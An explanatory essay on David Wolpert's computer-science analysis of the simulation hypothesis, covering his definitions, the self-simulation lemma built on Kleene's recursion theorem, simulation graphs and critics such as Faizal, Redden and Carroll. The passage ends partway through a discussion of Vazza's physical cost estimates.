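# David Wolpert's computer-science analysis of the simulation hypothesis

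## What the paper asks and how it defines a simulated universe

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our universe is a computation running on a computer. In the popular version, a being in some other universe has written a program, and everything we observe, including ourselves and our instruments, is a set of variables that the program updates from one moment to the next. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that one of three propositions must be true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a simulation, and much of the debate since has been about how probable that is. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the debate skipped a more basic question. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) asks what it means for one universe to simulate another, and which universes could do it. One of its conclusions is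 that a universe can simulate itself under certain assumptions.

Wolpert first posted the paper on 9 April 2024 as *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) and revised it that June. *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published it under its present title in late 2025; the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) gives the date as 1 December. Wolpert's online version of January 2026 uses the title of the journal version, but his March 2026 version returns to the earlier title and much of the earlier wording.

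### Turing machines and computable functions

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the head reads the symbol under it. Based on that symbol and the machine's current internal state, the rules determine what the head writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a special halt state, it stops, and the string then on the tape is its output. A machine may never stop on some inputs.

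Each Turing machine has a finite rule table, which can be written as a finite string. Putting these strings in order gives every machine a number. Wolpert writes Tᵏ(x) for the output of machine number k on the input x, and leaves it undefined if the machine runs forever. The numbering allows one machine to take another's number as input. A universal computer takes k and x and produces the same output that machine k would produce on x. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its owner could add more memory every time it ran short. Wolpert has this sort of device in mind when he puts a "Turing machine" inside a universe, and he does not require a literal tape.

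A function is computable if some program returns its value in finite time for every input. Addition is computable, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute the function that gives 1 if machine k eventually halts on input x and 0 if it never does. Running machine k on x gives the answer only if the machine halts. An observer who has waited a billion steps still doesn't know whether it will halt later.

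### A universe with a computer in it

Wolpert divides a universe V into a computer and everything else, and writes

V = W × N.

N is the set of possible states of the computer, which Wolpert takes to be all finite strings of bits. There are infinitely many such strings, so N can represent a memory that can always grow. W is the set of possible states of the rest of the universe, including the people who operate the computer. W can be as large as one likes, but he assumes it is finite so that a description of the computer's surroundings will fit on its input. A state of the whole universe is a pair (w, n).

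In Wolpert's model, time runs in discrete steps, and the present state fixes all later ones. The evolution function g(t, w, n) gives the state of the universe at time t if it began in state (w, n). Wolpert uses "universe" to mean a portion of a universe, possibly coarse-grained, meaning that many fine-grained states are lumped into one. He can therefore assume that W is finite without assuming that the whole cosmos is. The model can include chance through an extra tape of random bits. He mostly leaves quantum mechanics and relativity for later work.

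Now take a second universe V′ = W′ × N′ with its own evolution function g′. According to Wolpert's Definition 1, V simulates V′ if, for every initial state (w′, n′) of V′ and every target time Δt′, there is a way of setting V up so that its computer ends up holding the state of V′ at that time. The set-up has three ingredients: a starting state η for the computer, a starting state ω for its surroundings, and a waiting time τ. The requirement is that

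g(t, ω, η)_N = ⟨g′(Δt′, w′, n′)⟩ for every t ≥ τ.

The subscript N denotes the computer's half of V's state, and the angle brackets denote a single string that encodes both halves of the state of V′. The equation must hold at every time from τ onwards, so the computer has to halt with the answer in its memory and leave it there.

Three functions supply η, ω and τ for each initial state and target time, and Wolpert requires them to be computable unless he says otherwise. The set-up may differ from one target time to the next, so the operators could use one program to find the state of V′ at step 1,000 and an unrelated one for step 1,001. The computer also doesn't have to produce the history between the initial state and the target time. Anyone who pictures a simulation as a world unfolding moment by moment on a machine will find this definition rather thin. Wolpert also gives a version in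 which the computer outputs a series of states, and says his results carry over to it with minor changes.

### The two assumptions, and where the computing happens

The paper relies on two assumptions. The physical Church-Turing thesis (PCT), in Wolpert's sense, holds for a universe if its evolution function g is computable. Other writers use the name for looser claims, many of them about what people could build or measure, and Wolpert grants that some readers may think his definition deserves a different name. The reverse physical Church-Turing thesis (RPCT) holds if the universe can contain a universal computer. Formally, for every machine number k and every input y on which machine k halts, there must be a way to set up the computer and its surroundings so that, after some time, the computer holds Tᵏ(y).

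Wolpert works out what follows for any universe in which one or both assumptions are true. He does not assert that either holds in our universe, and says that this depends on the actual laws of physics.

A universe can satisfy both the RPCT and Definition 1 even if nothing in it computes, because neither limits how much of the work the set-up functions may do, as long as they are computable. In a universe where nothing ever happens, g(t, w, n) = (w, n) for all t, and the "computer" is in effect a notebook with unlimited pages. To make the notebook simulate V′, the set-up function works out the state of V′ at the target time and writes it on the first page at time 0. If V′ obeys the PCT, that set-up function is computable, and the notebook holds the right answer from then on, which is all that Definition 1 requires. The notebook satisfies the RPCT in the same way, with Tᵏ(y) written in it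 at the start.

Wolpert deliberately left the set-up functions free, so that the beings who run the computer can feed it data or even overwrite its program partway through. He remarks that these functions could be uncomputable without harm, since nobody in the theory has to construct them. But he also defines a strict form, the "pristine" RPCT, in which the computer starts with only the number k, and the input y is in the surroundings. Because W is finite, this can cover only inputs short enough to fit there. The notebook does not qualify, since it would still contain k at the end. The self-simulation result relies on the strict form, so the loophole weakens that result less than it weakens the plain notion of one universe simulating another.

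A similar worry applies to Wolpert's example of a universe that meets both assumptions. He takes point masses moving under Newton's laws and labels their trajectories with the successive states of a computer, so that the labels go through the steps of a computation as the masses move. The labelled system has a computable evolution function and satisfies the ordinary RPCT but not the pristine one.

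But the masses serve only as a clock, and the computing is done in assigning the labels. Any system that passes through a series of distinct states can be labelled this way, and whoever assigns the labels must already know what the computer does next. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this objection to loose accounts of physical computation around 1990. Searle's example was a wall that, under a suitable mapping, would be running a word processor. The common reply that a real computer must also respond correctly to inputs it did not happen to receive does not help here, because one can label the trajectories from every other starting point in the same way. A better test is whether an observer could read off the label at time t without doing the computation. A laptop passes because the code that links voltages to bits is short and its designers fixed it before anyone ran a program, whereas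 masses whose labels come from the computation itself do not pass.

Another version of the paper uses a different example, a sealed-off region of our own universe that evolves by Hamilton's equations, the standard equations of classical mechanics. The physics is more realistic, but Wolpert simply assumes that part of the region acts as a universal computer. He also assumes that the coarse-grained description is deterministic. This is a strong assumption, because two fine-grained states in the same coarse-grained cell will often be in different cells later, however well the region is isolated.

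None of this affects the theorems, which are conditional on the assumptions. A Turing machine running beside an inert environment is enough to show that a universe can consistently obey both assumptions, because running the machine for t steps gives its state at time t. The Newtonian example gives no reason to think that Newtonian matter can compute. Existing computers are better evidence for that, as are constructions in which the dynamics perform the computation. Wolpert cites one by Robert Cardona and colleagues, who constructed flows of an ideal fluid that can carry out any Turing machine's computation.

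### Whether physics is computable

Some researchers have openly opposed the PCT. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that no algorithm can capture physics, and they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They start from quantum gravity, the theory that physicists hope will unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, and from which space and time are supposed to emerge. They treat this theory as a formal system with a language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. If the system is consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some of its sentences are true but unprovable within it, and Tarski's theorem implies that it cannot define truth for its own sentences. They also draw on Gregory Chaitin's work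 on algorithmic information to argue that the system cannot decide sentences above a certain complexity.

Faizal and colleagues then identify the unprovable truths with physical facts, such as the detailed microscopic state of a particular black hole. To cover these facts, they add an external "truth predicate", which certifies truths that no algorithm can derive, and they hold that nature actualises it. They argue that a simulation would leave these truths out because it runs an algorithm, and conclude that our universe is not a simulation.

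Some of the problems with Faizal and colleagues' argument are purely logical. They distinguish truth from provability but define "true" as true of the natural numbers, so Gödel's theorem gives them only unprovable statements of arithmetic. They assert the link from these to black holes without deriving it. Their version of Chaitin's theorem is also too strong. For a long enough random string s, the sentence "s = s" is as complex as one likes, yet any system with the usual rules for equality proves it in one line. Chaitin's limit applies to statements that a particular string has high complexity.

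Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, argues that something can be simulated even if some facts about it are unprovable. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a short fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. People have shown how to build a universal computer out of patterns on this grid, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a cheap computer can easily run the game, because computing the next frame doesn't require solving that undecidable problem.

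Wolpert's PCT is a claim about the state of a universe at a given time t, whereas "will it ever settle down?" is a question about all future times. Every universe that contains a universal computer raises undecidable questions of the second kind, but they don't make its evolution uncomputable. If they did, no universe could obey both the PCT and the RPCT, and the lone Turing machine described above obeys both. As Redden says, ruling out simulation would require a physical process that has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. Nobody has shown that such a process can exist.

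Faizal and colleagues do cite results from physics. One is that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum material, whether it has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to excite the material out of its lowest state. Another concerns whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. Wolpert says in a footnote that results of this kind do not contradict the PCT because they concern properties that no experiment can measure. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes much the same objection in comments on the argument quoted by the blog Skeptophilia. She says that no one has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity, and that the known cases all take some limit to infinity, such as infinitely many atoms. For a finite sample of a material, a computer can calculate the gap to any desired accuracy.

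The journal that carried the original article later printed a largely favourable letter by Khan, *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, which asked whether "non-algorithmic understanding" was something human. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal that it was not. They say that nature itself contains both algorithmic and non-algorithmic truths, and that the only alternative is that reality is inconsistent. They do not mention Redden, whose example shows a third possibility. Some patterns in the Game of Life never settle down, and for some of those patterns a given formal system cannot prove this. The grid makes the fact true simply by running, and so does any computer that simulates the grid, so the simulation leaves nothing out.

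Two other critics, the physicist Melvin Vopson and his colleague Javier Moreno, raised a different objection. They told Popular Science, for its article *Why we (probably) aren't living in a computer simulation*, that the argument wrongly assumes that the simulating computer must obey the rules of the simulated world. Their objection is partly fair, but it doesn't help Wolpert. If our universe were uncomputable, only a machine more powerful than any Turing machine could simulate it, and he explicitly excludes universes that contain such machines. He needs Redden's reply, which preserves the PCT.

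The PCT could still be false. Wolpert notes that theorists have devised physical systems, admittedly contrived ones, that are uncomputable in some sense. But claims of this sort often turn out to be weaker than they first seemed. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson discusses a difficulty physicists had in simulating certain particle theories on a computer, which some had taken as a sign that nature is not computable. It now seems to be a technical problem with technical solutions. Aaronson concludes that a piece of physics isn't noncomputable just because the first simulation method someone thinks of fails.

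### Was Wolpert first?

Wolpert presents his definitions as the first formalisation of the simulation hypothesis. The only earlier work in computer science that he considers even tangentially related is his own set of semi-formal results. The Santa Fe Institute likewise describes his work as the "first mathematically precise framework".

That is too strong, because two years earlier *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (Wilson, Dickey and colleagues, 2022) had offered what it also called a mathematically rigorous framework for the hypothesis, built on Turing machines. In this model, a "global" machine's tape holds a description of a "local" machine, a stretch of tape for the local machine to use, and scratch space that the local machine can never access. The global machine may take many steps to compute one local step, and the local clock advances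 only when the update is complete. Wilson and colleagues argue that the local machine cannot work out how much time or memory its own simulation takes, and they conjecture that the problem of proving our universe to be a simulation is undecidable. They compare their results to the halting problem. That comparison is generous, because the proof relies on the local machine's having no access to the scratch space. Still, the paper gives formal definitions and explicitly addresses the simulation hypothesis. Wolpert's bibliography lists neither this paper nor *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), which used Turing machines coupled to physical systems to argue that the hypothesis has no predictive power.

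In the 2022 model, the global machine is a bare Turing machine with no universe around it, so one cannot ask whether a computer could simulate the universe it is in. Wolpert makes that question possible by splitting V into W and N, and he applies the same definition to any pair of universes, whatever their laws. He also separates the PCT from the RPCT, a distinction that isn't needed in the 2022 model because the universal computer is given from the start. His claim to be first is reasonable for this more general definition, but the simulation hypothesis itself had been formalised by 2022 at the latest.

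## How a computer can simulate the universe that contains it

Wolpert approaches self-simulation through the simulation lemma, an easier result about two different universes. He proves in three steps that if a universe V obeys the RPCT and a universe V′ obeys the PCT, then V can simulate V′.

1. V′ obeys the PCT, so its evolution function g′ is computable. Some machine, number k, therefore turns the string ⟨Δt′, w′, n′⟩ (a target time and an initial state) into ⟨g′(Δt′, w′, n′)⟩, the encoded state of V′ at that time.
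2. V obeys the RPCT. For this k and any such input string, there is a way to set up V's computer and its surroundings so that the computer ends up holding machine k's output.
3. That output is the state of V′ at the target time, so the set-up meets Definition 1.

The RPCT, as Wolpert writes it, only requires the computer to hold the output at one moment, whereas Definition 1 requires the computer to hold it from then on. Wolpert therefore assumes that the computer halts and that its output then stays unchanged.

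The lemma follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it makes precise the common intuition that our universe must be computationally simple enough for someone else's computer to run it. The case where V′ is V itself is more interesting.

### Why self-simulation looks impossible

Many people have assumed that no computer could simulate the universe that contains it. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), for instance, lists among its constraints "the impossibility of simulating the universe at full scale from within". The computer is only part of the universe, but it would have to represent all of it, including itself. The simulated universe would also contain a simulated computer, which would be simulating another universe with another computer in it, apparently without end.

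The worry about size is easier to answer. The computer needs enough memory and time, but it does not need to be bigger than itself. Its memory can always grow, so a string that encodes the state of W × N fits into N.

A subtler difficulty appears when one puts V′ = V in the simulation lemma. The lemma then supplies a set-up for calculating what V would do from any initial state (w, n). But in that set-up the computer starts in some state η, loaded with a program and a description of n, and η is generally not n. The computer is working out the future of a universe that began differently, perhaps one in which it was switched off. This already satisfies Definition 1 with V′ = V, though few people would call it self-simulation. For the computer to calculate the future of the universe it is actually in, its starting state must solve

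n = N̂(k, ⟨Δt, w, n⟩),

where N̂ is the function that supplies the computer's starting state under the RPCT. This is a fixed-point equation, with the unknown n on both sides. The starting program has to describe a universe that contains that very program. Wolpert points out that the equation might have no solution at all, or might have one only for some very particular state of the surroundings.

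### A program that uses its own code

Programmers meet a small version of this problem when they try to write a program that prints its own code. The obvious attempt is a command to print some quoted text. But the text would have to include the print command and the quoted text, which would have to include them again, and so on. The following instruction avoids the trap:

Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

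A clerk who obeys the instruction reproduces it exactly. The quoted words contain a recipe for building the whole instruction out of those words, not a copy of the whole, and the clerk uses them twice.

The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938, extends the trick from printing to any computation. For every computable function Q(x, y) there is a machine number e such that

Tᵉ(x) = Q(x, e) for every x.

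A programmer can thus write a program as if its own finished code were available as data. Printing is the case Q(x, y) = y. The theorem also covers a function that a program can compute only for some inputs, and machine e then runs forever on the others. The proof is short:

1. For each number t, let S(t) be the number of the machine that takes an input x and runs machine t on the pair (t, x). In symbols, Tˢ⁽ᵗ⁾(x) = Tᵗ(t, x). Finding S(t) is clerical work, since it only means pasting t into a standard program.
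2. Q(x, S(t)) is a computable function of t and x, so some machine k computes it: Tᵏ(t, x) = Q(x, S(t)).
3. Now give machine k its own number by setting t = k. The right-hand side becomes Q(x, S(k)), and by step 1 the left-hand side is Tˢ⁽ᵏ⁾(x). So e = S(k) is the number we wanted.

Wolpert takes this proof from *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010). Moschovakis admits that the proof "has always seemed too short and tricky". When students asked Kleene how he had found it, he replied, perhaps facetiously, that he just "fiddled around".

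### The self-simulation lemma

Suppose V obeys the PCT and the strict, "pristine" form of the RPCT, in which the program starts in the computer and the data start in the surroundings. Let Δt be a target time.

1. By the PCT, ⟨g(Δt, w, n)⟩ is a computable function of w and n once Δt is fixed.
2. Use this function as Q in the recursion theorem. The theorem yields a program n* such that Tⁿ*(w) = ⟨g(Δt, w, n*)⟩ for every state w of the surroundings.
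3. Load n* into the universe's own computer at time 0, with the surroundings in any state w. By the pristine RPCT, after some time τ the computer holds Tⁿ*(w).
4. Putting the last two steps together, g(τ, w, n*)_N = ⟨g(Δt, w, n*)⟩.

Both sides of this equation start from the same state, (w, n*). The left side is what the computer holds at time τ, and the right side encodes the state of the whole universe, including the computer, at time Δt. The program n* does not depend on w, so whoever writes it need not know anything about the state of the surroundings.

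The ordinary RPCT would not be enough for step 3. Under it, the operators might have to load a translated version of n*, or put w into the computer at the start, to get the right output. The real initial state would then no longer be (w, n*), and the computer's output would describe a history that never took place. Under the pristine form, the computer starts with only n*, and the universe's own dynamics have to bring w in afterwards, for example through a sensor or a person at a keyboard. The restriction to inputs that fit in W does not affect the proof, because the only inputs it gives the program are states of W.

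Wolpert illustrates this with a laptop that has extendable memory and the program already loaded. The owner enters a description of everything outside the laptop, including the owner, then isolates the machine and lets it run. When it halts, its memory holds the state of the laptop and of everything else at time Δt.

A universe can obey both the PCT and the pristine RPCT, so the lemma applies to at least one case. An example is the earlier Turing machine beside an inert environment, if the machine begins by copying the environment's state onto its tape. Wolpert suggests that solving the fixed-point equation shows that a universe can obey both assumptions, but as it stands this can't be right, because the lemma starts from those assumptions.

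The proof of the recursion theorem also gives a mechanical procedure for finding n* from a program for g. Infinitely many programs would work for any given Δt, some faster than others, but a new target time requires a new program. Wolpert leaves open whether a single n* could work for every Δt, but his equations imply that it could not. Tⁿ*(w) is one string, so it could describe the universe at every Δt only if the universe never changed from step 1 onwards, and a computer in such a universe could not compute anything further.

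### Why the answer comes late

Wolpert proves that a self-simulating computer always finishes after the moment it is simulating, so τ > Δt. Suppose instead that it finished at or before Δt. Definition 1 requires it to keep its answer from then on, so the answer would still be in memory at Δt. The computer's state at Δt would then equal the code for the whole universe's state at Δt:

n_Δt = ⟨w_Δt, n_Δt⟩.

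If the code for a pair is always longer than the code for its second part, the string n_Δt would be longer than itself, which is impossible.

Wolpert assumes only that the length of the code is non-decreasing, which is too weak. Georg Cantor's way of numbering pairs meets that condition but gives the pair (0, 0) the number 0, so a computer in state 0 would already hold a correct description of a universe in state (0, 0). A simple fix is to write every bit of w twice, then the marker 01, then n, which makes the result always at least two bits longer than n.

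The delay also depends on the rule that the computer must keep its answer. For example, if a computer's surroundings never change, it could write down "surroundings in state w, computer blank" and then wipe its memory for good. The note would correctly describe, in advance, the whole universe after the wipe. Definition 1 does not count this as a simulation because the answer is gone by the target time. The lemma therefore limits only answers that stay in memory, and does not rule out every forecast a computer could make of the universe around it.

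The finishing time also does not have to rise steadily with Δt. The program for step 1,001 may finish sooner than the one for step 1,000, as long as it finishes after step 1,001.

### How deep the nesting goes

The delay helps explain what happens to the regress. Most naturally, n* would reconstruct its own code, set up a model universe whose computer contains that code, and advance the model one step at a time until it reaches Δt. The model computer is then partway through its own run, which n* does not have to simulate to the end.

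Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer takes ten steps to simulate one step of its universe, with no start-up time. If Δt = 1,000, the run ends at step 10,000. By then the simulated universe has reached step 1,000, and its computer, working at the same rate, has simulated 100 steps. The next two computers further in have simulated 10 steps and 1 step, and the one after that has not completed any. So there are four simulated universes when the real computer halts. Raising Δt to 10,000 would add a fifth. None of the simulated computers finishes its run, because each would have to reach step 10,000 of its own universe, and the outermost simulation stops at step 1,000.

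Wolpert writes that if the lemma applies to us, there is an "infinite regress of copies of you" inside successive layers of computers. With any constant slowdown greater than one, the regress is infinite only in the limit. The number of layers grows without bound as Δt grows, but it is finite at every finite time, so the computation can end. The copies are also at different moments of their histories, at steps 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 in the example.

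### Cheating

Some ways of satisfying the lemma can hardly be called simulation. In what Wolpert considers perhaps the most egregious case, the computer stays blank until Δt and then copies the observed state of its surroundings into memory, without calculating anything. Because the computer itself was blank at Δt, the copy amounts to a record of the whole universe at that time.

To exclude the copying trick, Wolpert adds two conditions. The universe must follow the same rule at every step, and the computer must be "shielded", meaning that after some early step k its surroundings no longer affect it. His formal definition of shielding doesn't exclude the trick, because it covers only the computer's state at time Δt. In the trick, that state is blank whatever the surroundings are doing, and the copying happens one step later. In his prose, Wolpert requires the shielding to hold at all times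 after k, which does rule out the trick.

Wolpert himself describes a milder trick that works even with a permanent shield. The computer reads in the initial state of its surroundings, w₀, and then only counts up to Δt. Its memory now contains Δt, w₀ and the counter. It leaves these in place, records its internal state at Δt, and calculates from w₀ the state of its surroundings at Δt. Once it has added the result, its memory holds the full state of the universe at Δt. In a further example, the computer never idles. It applies the same method repeatedly and generates a series of past states of the universe in the right order.

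I̶n̶ neither example does the recursion theorem play any part.

The computer can't give its answer until after Δt, so if it has spare memory, it can record its own state at Δt and then calculate only the state of its surroundings. Simulating itself, the part of the task that looked paradoxical, then only requires keeping this record. The recursion theorem makes a stronger kind of self-simulation possible, in which the computer calculates its own state at Δt from the initial conditions instead of remembering it, but neither Definition 1 nor the shielding condition requires this.

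### Wolpert's earlier limits on prediction

The delay recalls Wolpert's (1996) proof that nobody can build a computer that takes the state of any physical system and always predicts its future before it happens. No computer is guaranteed to be "processing information faster than the universe". Wolpert extended the result to statements about the past in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, and gave it a simpler form in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). The 2007 paper defines a device as anything that can be set up in various ways and then gives a yes or a no. Every such device has some yes-or-no question about the universe that it is not guaranteed to answer correctly.

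The argument is a version of the liar paradox. In it, a device must answer a yes-or-no question at eleven o'clock. The question concerns the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the device answers "yes", and asks whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If the device answers "yes", it is wrong because the universe will be inside the set. If it answers "no", it is wrong because the universe will be outside the set, provided that different states never merge into one. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the one who must answer is Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present.

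Neither extra time nor extra computing power helps with such a question. Wolpert notes that the limit holds even if the answer comes after the event, or if the device's program already contains the correct answer. The delay therefore cannot explain why self-simulation is compatible with the earlier limit. They are compatible because a self-simulating computer describes one earlier state, which is a different task from answering every question about that state. Suppose a programmer extends n* so that it displays "yes" if the simulated computer will eventually display "no", and "no" if it will display "yes". The extended program is a new initial state with a new history, and it has to follow the simulated computer all the way to its answer. This time the regress is real, so the program that the recursion theorem supplies never halts.

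### Earlier machines that copy or simulate themselves

John von Neumann designed a pattern that builds a duplicate of itself in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a fixed rule. His design refuted earlier arguments that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself. Wolpert observes that von Neumann's proof is essentially the same as Kleene's. Von Neumann's duplicate operates independently once built, whereas a self-simulating computer keeps running its copy, along with a copy of everything around it.

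Wolpert also distinguishes his result from the familiar case of a universal machine that receives its own code as input. Given its code and a string w, such a machine calculates what it would do if its input were w alone. But its actual input is the code together with w, so it is not simulating its own actual run. Supplying the actual input in full would take an infinitely long string. The program n* avoids this problem by constructing its code instead of receiving it.

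Wolpert believes that the idea of self-simulation is new apart from informal musings, but at least the term is older. In *The Self-Simulation Hypothesis Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Irwin, Amaral and Chester (2020) proposed that the physical universe is a "strange loop" that simulates itself. Their self-simulation is mental and governed by an axiom they call the principle of efficient language, and they use it to interpret quantum mechanics. Wolpert's simulation runs on an ordinary computer inside the universe, and he derives its possibility from stated assumptions about computability.

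## Chains and loops of simulations

A simulated universe may be able to simulate its simulator. If V and V′ both obey the PCT and the RPCT, Wolpert's simulation lemma applies in both directions, so each can simulate the other and neither has more computational power. If another universe simulates ours, the lemma guarantees that ours can simulate it in return only if ours obeys the RPCT and the other obeys the PCT. The Santa Fe Institute goes further and says that if some universe can simulate ours accurately, "nothing prevents" ours from simulating it in return. But a universe that can be simulated can't always simulate others. For example, if a universe's computer memory goes blank after one step and stays blank, its evolution is easy to compute, so any universe that obeys the RPCT can simulate it, but its blank memory can't simulate anything of interest.

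### "Can simulate" and "is simulating"

Definition 1 describes what a universe could do with a suitable set-up. One set-up lets V simulate V′, and a separate one lets V′ simulate V. In the first simulation, the computer in V′ may be switched off or running something else. So even if each universe can simulate the other, neither simulation has to show the other universe running a simulation.

Wolpert describes a case where aliens simulate us on their computer while we simulate them on ours, and he calls this self-simulation "one step removed". He does not prove that such a loop can occur. The institute's press release lists closed loops among the questions his work raises.

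Wolpert's method extends to one version of the loop, in which both universes obey the PCT and the pristine RPCT, with fixed initial surroundings w and w′ and fixed target times Δt and Δt′.

1. For each program n that V's computer might start with, let F(n) be a program that calculates ⟨g(Δt, w, n)⟩, the state V will reach. Finding F(n) only means pasting n, w and Δt into a standard program.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program n* that uses its own code to find F(n*) and then calculates ⟨g′(Δt′, w′, F(n*))⟩.
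3. Start V in the state (w, n*) and V′ in the state (w′, F(n*)). Each computer eventually holds a correct description of the other universe, including the other computer, at the chosen time.

At least one of the computers has to finish late. If V's computer finished by Δt and V′'s computer finished by Δt′, each memory would contain an encoded copy of the other plus something more. Each memory string would then be longer than the other, which is impossible.

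In the construction above, both universes evolve on their own, and each contains a computer that correctly simulates the other. This leaves open whether each universe could exist only as a computation inside the other. Wolpert's definitions have no way to express that one universe depends on another for its existence, and he deliberately does not distinguish "real" universes from simulated ones.

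### The simulation graph

To study larger arrangements, Wolpert defines a simulation graph, in which each universe is a point and an arrow runs from V to V′ whenever V can simulate V′. A universe that can simulate itself has an arrow to itself. Several arrows may lead to the same universe, so more than one set of beings could be simulating us.

Wolpert states that simulation is transitive: if V can simulate V′ and V′ can simulate V″, then V can simulate V″. The natural way to prove this is to set up V′ so that its computer ends with the state of V″, and then have V simulate V′ up to that moment. V's memory now holds

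⟨w′, ⟨w″, n″⟩⟩,

where w′ is the state of the surroundings in the middle universe. The innermost result is there, but it comes wrapped in the state of V′, and Definition 1 requires V's computer to hold ⟨w″, n″⟩ alone. Wolpert's proof leaves out the unwrapping. If V obeys the RPCT, this is a small omission, because V's computer can run a program that extracts the inner part.

Without the RPCT, transitivity can fail. Let V be a notebook that erases anything that isn't a well-formed description of a state of V′. V can simulate V′ by the method described earlier, with the answer written in at the start. But if the surroundings of V″ can be in a state that the surroundings of V′ cannot, V cannot store a description of that state, even if V′ can.

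When every universe in the graph obeys both the PCT and the RPCT, each universe has an arrow to every universe, including itself. Wolpert calls this graph trivial. It has no top or bottom, and transitivity adds no arrows because the simulation lemma already implies all of them.

Limiting how slow a simulation may be would give the graph some structure. For example, one could draw an arrow only if the worst-case time needed to reach step Δt′ grows no faster than some polynomial in Δt′. A chain of two such simulations still meets a polynomial limit, but a chain of two simulations that each meet a fixed limit may exceed it. If V takes ten steps to simulate one step of V′, and V′ takes ten to simulate one step of V″, the chain takes a hundred. A graph that allowed at most ten could then contain arrows from V to V′ and from V′ to V″ but none from V to V″.

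Wolpert also considers a weak RPCT, under which a universe's computer can run only some set K of Turing machines. V can then simulate V′ if K includes a machine that computes the evolution function of V′. Under this assumption, the graph can have levels. Universes on the same level can all simulate one another, and arrows between levels only point down. The popular picture of higher and lower realities needs some difference in computational power like this. Self-simulation is also possible without a universal computer, as long as K includes the right self-simulating program.

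Because simulation introduces delays, a path around the loop always comes back to a copy of V that is further behind, so Wolpert describes the path as a spiral. In an invented example, V takes three steps to simulate one step of V′, and V′ takes four to simulate one step of V. When V is at step 1,200, the V′ inside it is at step 400, and the V inside that is at step 100. Another round leads to a V at step 8. The graph still shows a loop because it has one point per universe, however far behind the copies are.

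Wolpert writes in one place that time is "sped up" in a universe that simulates itself, but in a footnote that the simulated universe runs more slowly. The footnote is right. The answer for step Δt always arrives after step Δt, so the simulated run lags. The simulated inhabitants wouldn't notice, since their clocks lag too.

### Carroll's argument that simulations must get coarser

A common objection to long chains is that they run out of computing power. The physicist Sean Carroll set it out in 2016 in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, after an audience member raised it at a conference. A simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one that simulates it, so any simulations it runs must have lower resolution. Eventually there is a bottom level whose inhabitants can't run realistic simulations.

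Carroll uses this to argue against the claim that we probably live in a simulation. If civilisations that can run simulations usually run many, most observers live on the bottom level. Anyone who assumes that we are typical observers should conclude that we live there too, and so could never simulate a civilisation. But the argument started from the premise that simulating civilisations is easy. One of the premises must therefore be false, and Carroll most doubts the premise that we are typical.

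Phil Koop, a reader of the blog, replied that resources might shrink by less and less at each level and approach some amount above zero. That could be true of speed, but a finite memory that shrinks at every level must eventually reach zero, because it loses at least one whole bit each time.

Wolpert considers the whole dispute moot. He says that the self-simulation lemma disproves Carroll's starting assumption, that each level must be computationally weaker than the one above it. He is right if "weaker" refers to which functions a computer can compute. A universal computer inside a simulation can compute everything that the computer outside can, given enough memory and time. But Carroll argues that there won't be enough, and the lemma can't refute this because it assumes memory that can grow without limit.

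Wolpert's model also has a bottom level at any given time, like Carroll's. As in the earlier example with a tenfold slowdown, only finitely many nested universes have completed a step by then, so one of them is the deepest. Wolpert's model has unlimited memory, which lets this level move further down as the run continues, whereas Carroll's bottom level is fixed.

A finite universe cannot simulate itself under Definition 1 if its rule never merges two states into one, as in classical mechanics, because the computer inside it has too few states. Suppose the computer has 6 bits of memory and its surroundings have 4 bits. The universe then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and because the rule never merges states, all of them remain possible at every target time. The computer has only 2⁶ = 64 states, so it can't give each state of the universe its own code. More generally, if the computer has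 M states and its surroundings have |W|, the universe has |W| × M states, which is more than M whenever |W| is at least 2.

The counting argument does not apply to Wolpert because his N is infinite. One can number all the pairs (w, n), just as one can number the strings n, so each pair can have its own string. A finite computer could still represent some states of its universe exactly, or it could represent all of them roughly, with the loss of resolution that Carroll describes.

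Wolpert grants that cosmology might prevent the RPCT from holding in our universe, but suggests that his analysis might still apply approximately. He doesn't work out an approximate version, which a reply to Carroll would need.

### What a simulation would cost under our physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza has put numbers on the resource problem. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) starts from the Bekenstein bound, a limit from black-hole physics on how much information a region can contain. A region of radius R and energy E can hold at most

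2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then uses the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit, k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the computer. He takes T to be about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

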